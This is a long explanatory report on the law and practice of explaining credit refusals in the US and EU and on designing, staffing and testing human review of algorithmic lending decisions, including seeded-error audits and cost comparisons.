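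The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. On the same day, the agency withdrew its guidance on investigating disputes, matching records by name alone and disclosing files to consumers. The guidance on disclosing files had interpreted the duty to disclose sources as covering both the original supplier and any company that resold the record. It was probably the most useful of these documents for an applicant trying to find out where a record came from.

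According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB withdrew 67 documents because its policy was now not to issue guidance, and its notice did not dispute their content. ECOA and the FCRA did not change. A lender that can't explain a refusal therefore faces much the same legal risk in court as before, since a judge would interpret the statute and the regulation directly, but it has less reason to worry about the CFPB.

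Regulation B changed in 2026, but its duty to give reasons apparently did not. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarizes a final rule of 22 April that removed the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage could be unlawful even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. KPMG (2026) describes a second rule, which cut back the collection of data on small-business lending. Neither summary mentions a change to the duty to give reasons.

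The April rule took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the first group to challenge it in court did not ask the judge to suspend it during the case, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. A second lawsuit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). While the rule stands, an applicant refused a loan because of "foreign deposits" is still entitled to hear that reason, but she will find it harder to act on it if the software merely counted payments from people with foreign-sounding names.

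### Earnest's drop-down menu

Two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts settled with Earnest Operations, a company that mainly makes and refinances student loans, in a case about the same duty. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced the settlement in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The agreement, the Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations in some detail. Earnest denied them, and no court ruled on them.

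An employee of the lender Earnest who refused an application by hand had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu left out educational variables that the company's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school and its Cohort Default Rate (the average rate at which the school's borrowers default). If the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee picked another. A graduate whose college had counted against her could have received a letter citing her finances instead, and might have spent time trying to improve them.

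Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to determine why the underwriting model had refused the applicant. According to the attorney general, these employees did this "without insight as to why the model declined the application". Earnest then gave the reason they chose in a legal notice as its own reason for the refusal.

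Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to the model, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override it on both approvals and prices. The company also had no practice for recording these overrides. Without a record of why an underwriter overrode the model, nobody can check afterward whether the applicant got the true reason.

Besides paying $2.5 million, Earnest agreed to use interpretable models for underwriting and to be able to validate each reason on every notice. It must also keep the inputs for each application, the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction. These records trace the data from the input onward but do not have to show who supplied each input, so Earnest could comply and still be unable to tell an applicant where a wrong figure came from.

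The 2026 rule does not seem to weaken the allegations about notices, which rest on the duty to give reasons. The claim about the Cohort Default Rate is more vulnerable. The attorney general alleged that the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than White applicants, and Regulation B no longer recognizes that kind of claim without intent. However, Massachusetts brought the whole case under its own consumer protection law, and a state can continue to do that regardless of the CFPB's priorities.

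### Dun & Bradstreet and the €10 phone contract

European applicants have a right to more than a list of reasons, at least if the decision was automated. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the assessment, and the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

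Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested very good credit, although it had actually judged that she couldn't be relied on for €10 a month. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The company added nothing, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough, and CK sued again.

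The next Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check all this.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result, in a form that the person can understand. She must be able to tell which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because few people could follow either. The complexity of the model doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

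The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the applicant how much a change in her data would have changed the result. An explanation like "we would have accepted you with one fewer unpaid bill" is short and needs no mathematics. It also lets her check the data against what she knows. If she has no unpaid bills, she knows the file is wrong.

Another part of the same article of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data, which lets them check it. If a company got the data from someone else, they are also entitled to any available information about the source, but a company that never recorded the source has nothing to disclose. The Austrian court had asked whether a meaningful explanation must include the origin of the input variables. The judgment doesn't list origin among what an explanation must contain, so an applicant who wants it should ask for it separately.

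Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected its calculation logic and exact data sources, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't decide the outcome in advance, so the Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets first was invalid in these cases.

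This compromise is fair in principle but slow. The first Austrian court ruled in CK's favor in October 2019, and she was still waiting for her explanation when the judgment came in February 2025. Few people who are refused a car loan will pursue a case for that long. The procedure is more likely to help them indirectly, if companies decide that disclosing disputed secrets is less trouble than sending each one to an authority.

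### Article 86 of the AI Act

The explanation that CK won applies to automated decisions. If a bank's reviewer really weighs the file and then refuses the loan, the bank can argue that it owes no such explanation, although the bureau may still owe one for the score. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for this situation. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, including those made by a person. The applicant can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

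If a reviewer approved a refusal, Article 86 would require the bank to explain what the system recommended and what the reviewer added. A bank whose reviewers leave no notes will struggle to explain what they added. Article 86 does not mention where the data came from, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, already gives consumers an explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing. Article 86 may therefore matter most for borrowers outside the directive, such as sole traders who borrow for their business.

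The starting date of Article 86 is also uncertain. It was due to apply from August 2026 and is not among the rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027, but it depends on a category of high-risk systems that is part of those rules. If an applicant relies on it before the end of 2027, the lender will probably reply that it doesn't apply yet.

### Can people spot a mistake in a refusal letter?

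All these rights assume that people who receive an explanation can find any error in it. The FCA tested this on 8,860 British adults recruited through an online panel. Each participant read five replies to credit card applications, imagined being the applicant, and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. They earned money for correct answers.

Two of the decisions were right. A third was a refusal based on false data, because the letter listed a debt collection account but the applicant's profile showed none. In the remaining two, the data was right but the algorithm's logic was faulty. It refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of a single debt collection account, and it ignored another applicant's income of £280,000.

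The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of letter. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources. The second listed only the facts the algorithm had used, and how important each one was. The third combined the first two, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision, such as "more than 0.5 debt collection accounts: reject".

| Letter | Challenged false data | Challenged reliance on one fact | Challenged ignored income | All five judged correctly, on average | Felt confident about challenging |
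|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% | 72% |
| Facts used | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% | 78% |
| Combination | 95% | 71% | 36% | 78% | 76% |
| Combination and rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 75% | 76% |

The long list of data made the false entry harder to spot, but only by two or three percentage points, and more than nine in ten people found it whichever letter they received. The choice of letter made much more difference to whether people spotted faults in the logic. The FCA researchers suspect that people who could see the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether the rule made sense. These people were also more confident than those with the plain list, although their judgements were worse. A lender that asks customers whether its letters are helpful could easily choose the wrong one.

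The experiment can't show that an explanation is better than none, because every group received one. It also made false data unusually easy to find. The mock letters in *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) put the actual value, "1", beside "debt collection accounts opened against you", and participants could compare it with a profile they had been told to trust. An American notice can give the reason without the value. The result is therefore good evidence for printing the applicant's data in the letter, but we can learn little from it about how well people would find false data if they were given only reasons.

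Three of the four letters also gave the source of each fact. People did about as well at finding the false entry with the letter that left the sources out. But the letters that gave sources attributed the false entry only to "credit reporting agencies", so participants couldn't tell which company to contact. The test ended once a participant had challenged the decision, which is when a real applicant would need the company's name.

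Applicants' challenges could still help a reviewer find data errors. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because of false data. At the rates for the first letter, 46 of those 50 would challenge the decision, and so would 6% of the other 950, or 57 people. Nearly 45% of the challenged refusals would then be based on false data, compared with 5% of all refusals. Real applicants have more reason to protest than participants whose pay depends on being right, so the true share would be lower. Even if it were half as high, a challenged refusal would be over four times as likely as the average refusal to be based on false data.

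Few applicants may realize that there is a person they could persuade. All the mock letters said that the tool helped the company's credit card officers and could not reject an application alone. Yet only 46% of those who got the plain list, and about 34% of those who also saw the rule, later picked the correct description, in which the algorithm flags risky profiles for manual review.

### "Insufficient income" from half the accounts

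Suppose a nurse in the US earns $2,600 a month from a hospital and $1,400 from a second job, which pays into an account at a different bank. She applies for a loan and lets the lender read both accounts. The connection to the second bank fails, and the lender's software doesn't detect the failure. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how a model may reduce a year of transactions to a few variables, such as average income and how much it fluctuates. In this case, the model calculates the nurse's average income as $2,600 a month because it has no data from the second account.

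With the new loan, the nurse's debt payments would be $1,300 a month. The lender limits these payments to 40% of income. The system calculates 50% and recommends refusal. On her real income of $4,000 a month, the share would be 32.5%, and she would qualify. The reviewer sees a steady salary and a loan too large for it. Nothing on the screen looks odd, so the reviewer approves the refusal.

The nurse's notice gives the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which is on the CFPB's sample form. This is the lender's actual reason, and it may well satisfy Regulation B. But she has no cause to suspect an error, so she will probably conclude that $4,000 a month isn't enough.

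The kind of explanation the European judges suggested would have shown her that she needed an income of $3,250, since $1,300 is 40% of that. She earns $750 more than that, so she would have known at once that the lender had the wrong figure, even without knowing where it came from. A letter that gave her income as "$2,600, from one account" would also have exposed the mistake, and it would have shown her what to fix.

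Whether American law gives her the source depends on how the transactions reached the lender.

| Where the lender got them | What the notice reveals | What she can ask for | Who has to put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer reporting agency | The reason and the agency's name | Her file and an investigation | The agency, if its report contains the wrong income |
| A company that only passes data along | The reason | The nature of the information, if she writes within 60 days | Probably nobody under the FCRA's dispute rules |
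| Her own accounts with the lender | The reason | An informal review | Nobody under those rules |

Companies that supply transaction data can disagree with their critics about whether they belong in the first row or the second. Even if they belong in the first, the nurse may have trouble correcting her data. She can dispute an income of $2,600 if the agency reported that figure. But if the agency sent a list of transactions and the lender calculated her income from it, every item on the list is correct and the problem is that others are missing. The FCRA's dispute procedure mainly covers what is already in a file.

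A European applicant would have a stronger position. She could demand a copy of the data, including the income figure, and the GDPR gives her an explicit right to have incomplete data completed. A company that corrects her data must normally tell everyone it disclosed the data to, even if she doesn't ask. She could also ask for a person to review the refusal, though the lender would not have to change its decision.

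The easiest remedy in either place is to send the lender her payslips. If a reviewer then overrides the refusal, she gets the loan, but the lender will still have her income recorded as $2,600 unless somebody also corrects that figure and repairs the connection. When she applies for a credit card a year later, the next reviewer will see the same low figure and may not see the payslips. Other lenders that use the same feed may have the same gap.

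The uncorrected figure can also affect the model. When the lender next trains it on past loans, the nurse will appear as someone who spent half her income on debt and repaid without trouble. One such case hardly matters, but if the feed often misses second accounts and reviewers often correct the income by hand, the model will learn that borrowers can carry more debt than they really can. It will then start recommending approval for people whose income actually is $2,600. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often corrections reach the stored data or the training set, so an applicant who wins her case can't know whether she will have to contest the same error again.

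## Building and testing the human review step

The nurse's lender had a reviewer and a lawful notice but still refused her because a connection to her second bank had failed. To prevent this, the lender needed to send her application to someone who could see that the income figure came from a single account and had time to ask about others. A review step depends on many such choices, and a lender can test most of them.

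### Choosing cases and showing their sources

Few lenders can carefully review every application, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to review. The German banks' yellow light flags mixed evidence but misses false records that point clearly to a refusal. A lender can fix this by adding a second rule, based on the quality of the evidence, that requires a person to review any application whose result depends on an entry that the applicant disputes, that the software estimated, or that the bureau matched without an identity number. Refusals that applicants challenge also deserve a review because, by the earlier estimate, they are several times as likely as other refusals to involve false data. The lender should also review a small random sample of the remaining applications to learn what its rules miss.

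Reviewers need a source record only for the decisive inputs, those that would change the recommendation if the lender removed them. To find these, the lender has to remove everything that came from one record at the same time. Suppose the three missed payments on the wrong woman's file also lowered an outside score that the model uses. If the lender removes the payments but leaves the score, her estimated risk might fall from 30% to 20%, still above the 14% cut-off, so the payments don't look decisive. If it removes both, the estimate falls to 11% and the recommendation changes. A lender can run this test only if it has kept the lineage that connects the score to the payments.

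For each decisive input, the screen should show the supplier, the date, how well the entry matched the applicant and whether anyone has disputed it. Some of this will often be missing, so the reviewer needs a rule for those cases.

### Verify, exclude or escalate

The reviewer should first try to verify the entry by asking the applicant or the supplier. In the earlier example, a conclusive check was worth about €58 on a €10,000 loan, so a phone call is usually worth making.

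If nobody can verify the entry by a set deadline, the lender can exclude it and run the model again. This protects applicants from unverified records, but it costs the lender money. When one in four such matches is wrong, the applicant's risk is about 25%, and the lender loses an average of about €770 on every €10,000 it lends at that risk. Borrowers with genuine missed payments would also learn to dispute them. Management should decide in advance which kinds of record to exclude, such as any debt without a named supplier, rather than leave the decision to a reviewer under pressure from an upset applicant. If the lender keeps an unverified entry and refuses the loan, it can at least tell the applicant which entry decided the case.

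Escalation makes sense for large loans and for suppliers whose entries repeatedly prove wrong. But it helps only if the next person knows more or can do more than the reviewer, for example because they have a contact at the bureau, and not if they are a manager with the same information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and how. The paper applies it to a hiring system with two official overseers and finds a risk that neither would take responsibility.

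### Authority, time and pay

Gaube and colleagues also list what overseers need to intervene, including permission, skill and willingness. A loan reviewer needs permission to override a recommendation and to put a case on hold, since a hold is often the right response to a doubtful record. The lender can limit this authority by loan size, but the limit should be the same for approvals and refusals. If a reviewer can refuse a recommended loan without a manager's consent but needs that consent to approve one the system would refuse, the lender will refuse more loans.

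Massachusetts alleged that underwriters at Earnest overrode the model without recording why, a problem that written reasons address. Most lenders that ask for reasons ask for them only when a reviewer overrides the model, which makes it quicker to agree. Reviewers should also have to write a sentence of explanation when they follow a recommendation even though the entry that decided it is unverified.

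The lender should base the workload on how long checking takes. In the earlier example, a reviewer had 40 files a day, and a quarter of them contained an entry that took half an hour to trace. If the rest of the work takes ten minutes a file, the average file takes 17.5 minutes, and a reviewer can complete 27 files in an eight-hour day.

Even with enough time, checking everything is a poor use of reviewers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of mistake the system tended to make. This was a small workshop about grading, but bank leaders have begun to describe a similar worry,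 that staff stop noticing errors when a model is usually right (Crosman, *Another potential AI problem*, 2026).

The way reviewers are paid can undo all of this. Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output. A bonus based only on defaults, by contrast, rewards needless refusals. The Chinese lender's change of incentives in July 2024 improved some kinds of override but made others worse. A lender could base part of a reviewer's evaluation on whether they made the required checks, since it can observe this immediately and it doesn't depend on luck.

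### Feedback, logs and a way to stop

Reviewers can't learn from overrides if they never hear how the loans turned out. But the quality of accepted applicants may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months, according to *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US. A lender therefore also needs quicker feedback, such as the test files described below.

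A useful log records the inputs and their sources, the model version, the recommendation, what the reviewer opened, how long they took, what they decided and why. It should also record corrections and whether they reached the stored data. If the nurse's lender had logged her payslips as a correction to a data feed, somebody reading all the reviewers' logs could have noticed that the same feed was failing for other customers. A reviewer who saw only her case could not have.

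That person needs the power to suspend the system and a threshold for doing so. Suppose the lender traces the decisive inputs of 200 random applications a week and normally finds about ten with an error. A count of at least 20 would occur by chance less than once in 200 weeks, so 20 is a reasonable trigger. The suspension should cover only the faulty part of the system. If all the errors come from one feed, the lender can disconnect that feed and keep using the model, provided the model still works without it. The lender also needs staff who can process applications by hand in the meantime, because without them managers are likely to keep delaying a suspension.

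### What the 1997 guidance said about overrides

For almost thirty years, the most specific American guidance on overrides was the OCC's 1997 text. It divided overrides into three types: policy overrides, which follow special rules for certain applications; informational overrides, which use facts the model lacks; and intuitive overrides, which it attributed to "gut feeling". Banks were to track each type, measure how the resulting loans performed, set a maximum override rate, and establish who could override a score and under what circumstances.

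The OCC defined the high-side rate as the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank refuses, and the low-side rate as the share of applicants below it whom the bank approves. If 600 of 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off and reviewers refuse 30 of them, the high-side rate is 5%. If reviewers approve 20 of the other 400, the low-side rate is also 5%.

Some banks sent scores in a middle band, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst and left these cases out of their override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended using the top of the band as the cut-off. Otherwise, banks could lower their override rate by widening the band. Under the OCC's recommendation, a yellow case approved by an analyst at one of the German banks would count as a low-side override.

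Overrides also raised fair lending concerns. Frequent overrides make it less likely that a bank applies the same criteria to everyone, according to a speaker quoted in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*. Examiners could compare applicants whom a bank had approved despite low scores with refused applicants from a protected group who had similar scores. If the refused applicants were as well qualified, the bank would have to explain why it had treated them differently.

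The guidance is aimed much more at preventing too many overrides than too few. It sets a maximum override rate but no minimum, so a reviewer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have had perfect figures. Still, a bank that followed the guidance would have known who overrode the model, why, and how the approved loans performed.

### The April 2026 guidance

The OCC withdrew this text on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, also rescinds the main 2011 guidance on models and replaces it with a document it issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2, contains the same document.

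The guidance says banks should test a model before using it, compare its output with real outcomes, and subject it to "effective challenge" by people with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. These people examine the model itself rather than approve its recommendations, but loan reviewers need the same qualities. The guidance does not mention overrides. It says that vendors may withhold their data and methods, and that banks should monitor the results of vendor models and learn what data went into them.

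The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes software that only applies fixed rules, such as the German banks' traffic lights, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". At a large American bank, the guidance therefore covers the model that estimates a borrower's risk of default but not the system that drafts the credit memo. Examiners can't criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices.

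Some older instructions may survive elsewhere. In its manual, the FDIC (2024) tells examiners to expect lenders to review "the performance of overrides", which is almost the same wording the OCC used in 1997. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must manage the risks of generative AI whether or not regulators publish guidance on it.

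### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Following an executive order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence", a term it says covers the same technologies as before along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". One of the framework's sixteen components covers human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls.

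The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, even when the technology is simple. A basic program that can move money may need more control than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. The level of human involvement may also depend on how easily the bank can reverse an action and how many cases it handles, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The framework lists provenance as a factor in a system's risk and covers lineage under data governance. It defines a human on the loop as someone with the authority and "practical ability" to intervene, which would exclude a person who monitors the system but has no time to intervene.

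| Part of the review step | OCC guidance of 1997 (withdrawn) | Joint guidance of April 2026 | OCC framework of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | Cases in a band around the cut-off | Not covered | More human involvement where failure would do more harm |
| Source of data | Training for staff who enter data | Quality of inputs, data behind vendor models | Provenance and lineage |
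| Overrides | Who may override, for what reasons, with what results | Not covered | Authority and practical ability to intervene |
| Workload | Not covered | Not covered | Number of cases may affect the level of involvement |
| Failing system | Move the cut-off or replace the model | Adjust or rebuild the model | Plans for suspension and recovery |

The third document, the OCC's framework for bank examiners, does not bind banks or set expectations for them, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC chose this approach because the technology is changing quickly and banks differ in size and risk. It calls the framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly. It also says that AI mostly adds to risks that banks already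 manage, such as credit and compliance risk, so examiners should not treat it as a separate category.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that this leaves borrowers unprotected. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework doesn't address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Better Markets also says the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every AI-assisted refusal and independent audits of lending models.

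The complaint about inconsistency has some basis. The framework's summary says that banks don't have to define a separate appetite for AI risk, while a later part, as Morrison Foerster describe it, says that the board and senior management may establish one. That part describes the board's role only in terms of what it "may" do. The complaint about explanations is weaker legally, because ECOA already requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons and the framework cannot change that, but it is stronger on enforcement. With the CFPB's circulars gone, a clear instruction to bank examiners to check those reasons would have been useful.

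The OCC is right that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. But a requirement to measure how many errors reviewers catch would not depend on the technology at all. It would apply equally to a scorecard from 1997 and a language model from 2026. (The OCC prepared the framework with the assistance of AI and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, though not how many mistakes that person found.)

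Examiners seem to ask for more than the documents call for. Sexton (2026) cites a June Reuters report in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in routine examinations about data governance, vendors, human oversight and whether they could shut a system down. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have usable tools without new rules. But their questions have less force when they find it hard to follow up on the answers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticize a bank.

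### European and international rules on data and logs

The AI Act comes closer to requiring source records. Article 10 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to manage the data it uses for training, validation and testing, and specifically mentions the origin of the data and the original purpose of collecting personal data. But this covers the records of past borrowers used to develop the model. Article 10 does not require a source for the three missed payments in a new applicant's file, so a lender could have a fully documented model and still assess the applicant on another person's debts.

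Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace how the system worked and identify risks. It lists some of what the log must contain for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and that list includes who verified the result. It has no such list for credit, so a lender's log could comply without showing which reviewer approved a refusal or what they looked at. The Act's general minimum for keeping logs is six months, although other laws can require longer. Six months is too short for a lender that wants to compare a reviewer's decisions with defaults one or two years later. The rules on recording and keeping logs are in the same part of the Act as Article 14 on human oversight, so they too will not apply until December 2027.

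Large banks have had to think about data lineage since at least 2013, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, published principles for combining and reporting risk data, usually called BCBS 239. Under these principles, banks should produce accurate, complete and timely figures, reconcile them with their sources, and define data consistently across the bank. The world's most systemically important banks had until January 2016 to comply, but the Committee reported in 2023 that only two of 31 fully did.

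The BCBS 239 principles were a response to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could not quickly add up their potential losses. They help banks get totals right but do much less to keep individual customers' records accurate. If a bank wrongly moves a €5,000 debt from one customer's file to another's, its total lending stays the same and the figures still reconcile. Banks could still use the systems they built for BCBS 239 to carry a data supplier's name from the bureau's report to the reviewer's screen.

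### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A lender can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding test files with known errors to the normal queue, a practice called seeding. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

The tester takes closed applications, changes the personal details, and alters one fact in each so that the recommendation becomes wrong. For example, the tester might add another person's debt to one file and remove half of the applicant's income from another. The right answer is the one the lender's own rules would give on the unaltered file. The original borrower's repayment record is not a good standard, because a sound loan can default through bad luck.

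Suppose the lender seeds 60 errors over three months and reviewers catch 42. The detection rate is 42/60, or 70%. With a share *p* from *n* files, the usual 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which here is 0.70 ± 0.116, or roughly 58% to 82%. A lender that has promised its supervisor a detection rate of at least 60% can't yet claim to have shown it. To reduce the margin to five percentage points, it would need about 320 seeded errors.

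The formula also assumes that the 60 results are independent. If six reviewers handled ten files each and some were consistently more careful than others, the results contain less information, and the true interval might be closer to 54% to 86%. Sixty files are too few to rank individual reviewers. If each reviewer saw five seeded errors, about one in six of those with a true catch rate of 70% would catch two or fewer by chance.

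The lender also has to seed sound files to measure the false-override rate. Suppose reviewers wrongly overturn six of 300, or 2%, with an interval of about 1% to 4%. If 5% of real recommendations are wrong, this rate and the catch rate above satisfy the accuracy condition and raise accuracy from 95.0% to 96.6%. But if reviewers actually catch only 58% of wrong recommendations and overturn 4% of sound ones, the unfavorable ends of both intervals, accuracy falls to 94.1%. Both rates are unlikely to be that bad, but a test of this size leaves some doubt about whether review improves accuracy.

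The kinds of error matter at least as much as their number. Suppose that 36 of the 60 errors contradicted something on the screen, and reviewers caught 33 of them, or 92%. In the other 24 files, the false record was consistent with everything else, and reviewers caught only nine, or 38%. The overall rate of 70% depends on how many errors of each kind the tester included, and a test with only obvious errors would produce a high rate that doesn't show how well reviewers perform in practice. If four out of five real errors are of the harder kind, reviewers will catch only about 48% of them overall.

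### Distinguishing skill from suspicion

A higher detection rate may only mean that reviewers have become more suspicious. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, after a theory that separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to raise an alarm. The standard measure of ability is

*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-override rate),

where *z*(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *x* of the curve below it.

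In an earlier example, a warning about automation bias raised the detection rate from 30% to 40% and the false-override rate from 2% to 4%. The first pair gives −0.52 + 2.05 = 1.53, and the second gives −0.25 + 1.75 = 1.50. The reviewers had become quicker to override and no better at judging when they should. If the lender instead showed them where the data came from, and detection rose to 50% while false overrides stayed at 2%, *d*′ would rise to 2.05. That would be a real improvement. (The measure relies on bell-shaped curves, which may not suit every kind of error, so a lender should use it to compare two arrangements and not as a grade.)

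### Keeping test files away from real applicants

Testers should never put an error into a live application, because a reviewer who misses it will refuse or overcharge a real person. A test file seeded with an error needs a fictional applicant whose details match nobody in the bureau's records, and a hidden marker that lets the lender's other systems recognize the file as a test.

The marker on a seeded file must stop the lender from paying out money, sending a notice, or making an inquiry that appears on somebody's credit file. It must also keep the file out of the lender's official statistics and the next model's training data. If a reviewer disputes a seeded debt, the message must go to the tester instead of the bureau, which might otherwise create a record for a person who doesn't exist. Someone on the testing team should answer the phone as the applicant or the supplier. If seeded applicants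 never answer, reviewers will soon learn to recognize them, and the test won't measure the checks that matter most.

The 360 test files in the example also take 72 hours of work, at 12 minutes each. Real applicants will wait longer unless the lender adds staff or lowers its targets for those months.

Reviewers should know that the lender uses test files, but not which files they are. A secret test would damage trust if they discovered it, and knowing that any file might be a test could make them more careful. The lender can tell reviewers the right answer soon after they decide on a test file, while feedback from real loans takes a year or two. The lender should keep seeded errors rare, however, because people look harder when errors are common. If the same reviewers handle 6,000 real files, 300 of them with an error, the test raises the share of wrong recommendations only from 5.0% to 5.7%.

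### Second reviews and override audits

Seeded files measure how reviewers handle the errors that a tester thought of. To learn how they handle other errors, the lender can send a random sample of real applications to a second reviewer who sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision.

Suppose two reviewers independently check 1,000 files. The first finds 30 with an error that changes the recommendation, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer therefore found 18 of the second's 24, which suggests a detection rate of 75%. If 30 errors are 75% of the total, there are about 40:

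30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together the reviewers found 36 of them, so both missed about four. This estimate assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find, which is doubtful here. Neither reviewer will notice a false debt that looks just like a true one, so the real number of errors is probably higher than 40. The lender should therefore trace every decisive input in a smaller sample to its supplier, whether or not it looks suspicious.

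Blind reviews also provide the comparison that a lender needs to see whether biased recommendations are skewing its reviewers' decisions.

An override audit starts from the cases in which the reviewer disagreed with the system, and the OCC's old categories are still useful for this. For an informational override, an auditor can check whether the new fact was true, for example by asking for the pension notice the reviewer cited. For an intuitive override, the auditor can check only the result. If the reviewer approved the loan, the lender can wait to see whether the borrower repays. If the reviewer refused it, the lender could include it in a sample for a blind second reviewer, who would approve the applications that seem sound. Repayment on those loans would show how often the first reviewer had been too strict, at least among applicants about whom the two reviewers disagreed.

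### When review costs more than it saves

A manager may reasonably object that human review is expensive and that a good model makes few mistakes. We can test this objection using the earlier lender, which gains €1,000 on a €10,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses €6,000 if not. Approving someone with a true default risk of 30% therefore costs the lender €1,100 on average, and refusing someone with a true default risk of 11% costs it €230 in expected profit. If the two errors are equally common, the average error costs €665.

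Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the false-override rate is 2%, and reviewers cost €45 an hour. The table compares a 12-minute review of every file with a 30-minute review of 200 selected files that contain 40 of the 50 errors.

| | All files, 70% detection | All files, 58% detection | 200 selected files, 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 35 | 29 | 28 |
| New errors | 19 | 19 | 3 |
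| Savings | €10,640 | €6,650 | €16,625 |
| Cost of review | €9,000 | €9,000 | €4,500 |
| Net result | +€1,640 | −€2,350 | +€12,125 |
| Errors that remain | 34 | 40 | 25 |

The objection is therefore a good argument against reviewing every file. Whether full review is profitable depends on a detection rate that most lenders have never measured, and even a favorable rate leaves little profit. Reviewing only selected files does better in every row that matters to the lender. It also leaves fewer errors, mainly because reviewers have fewer good recommendations to overturn by mistake.

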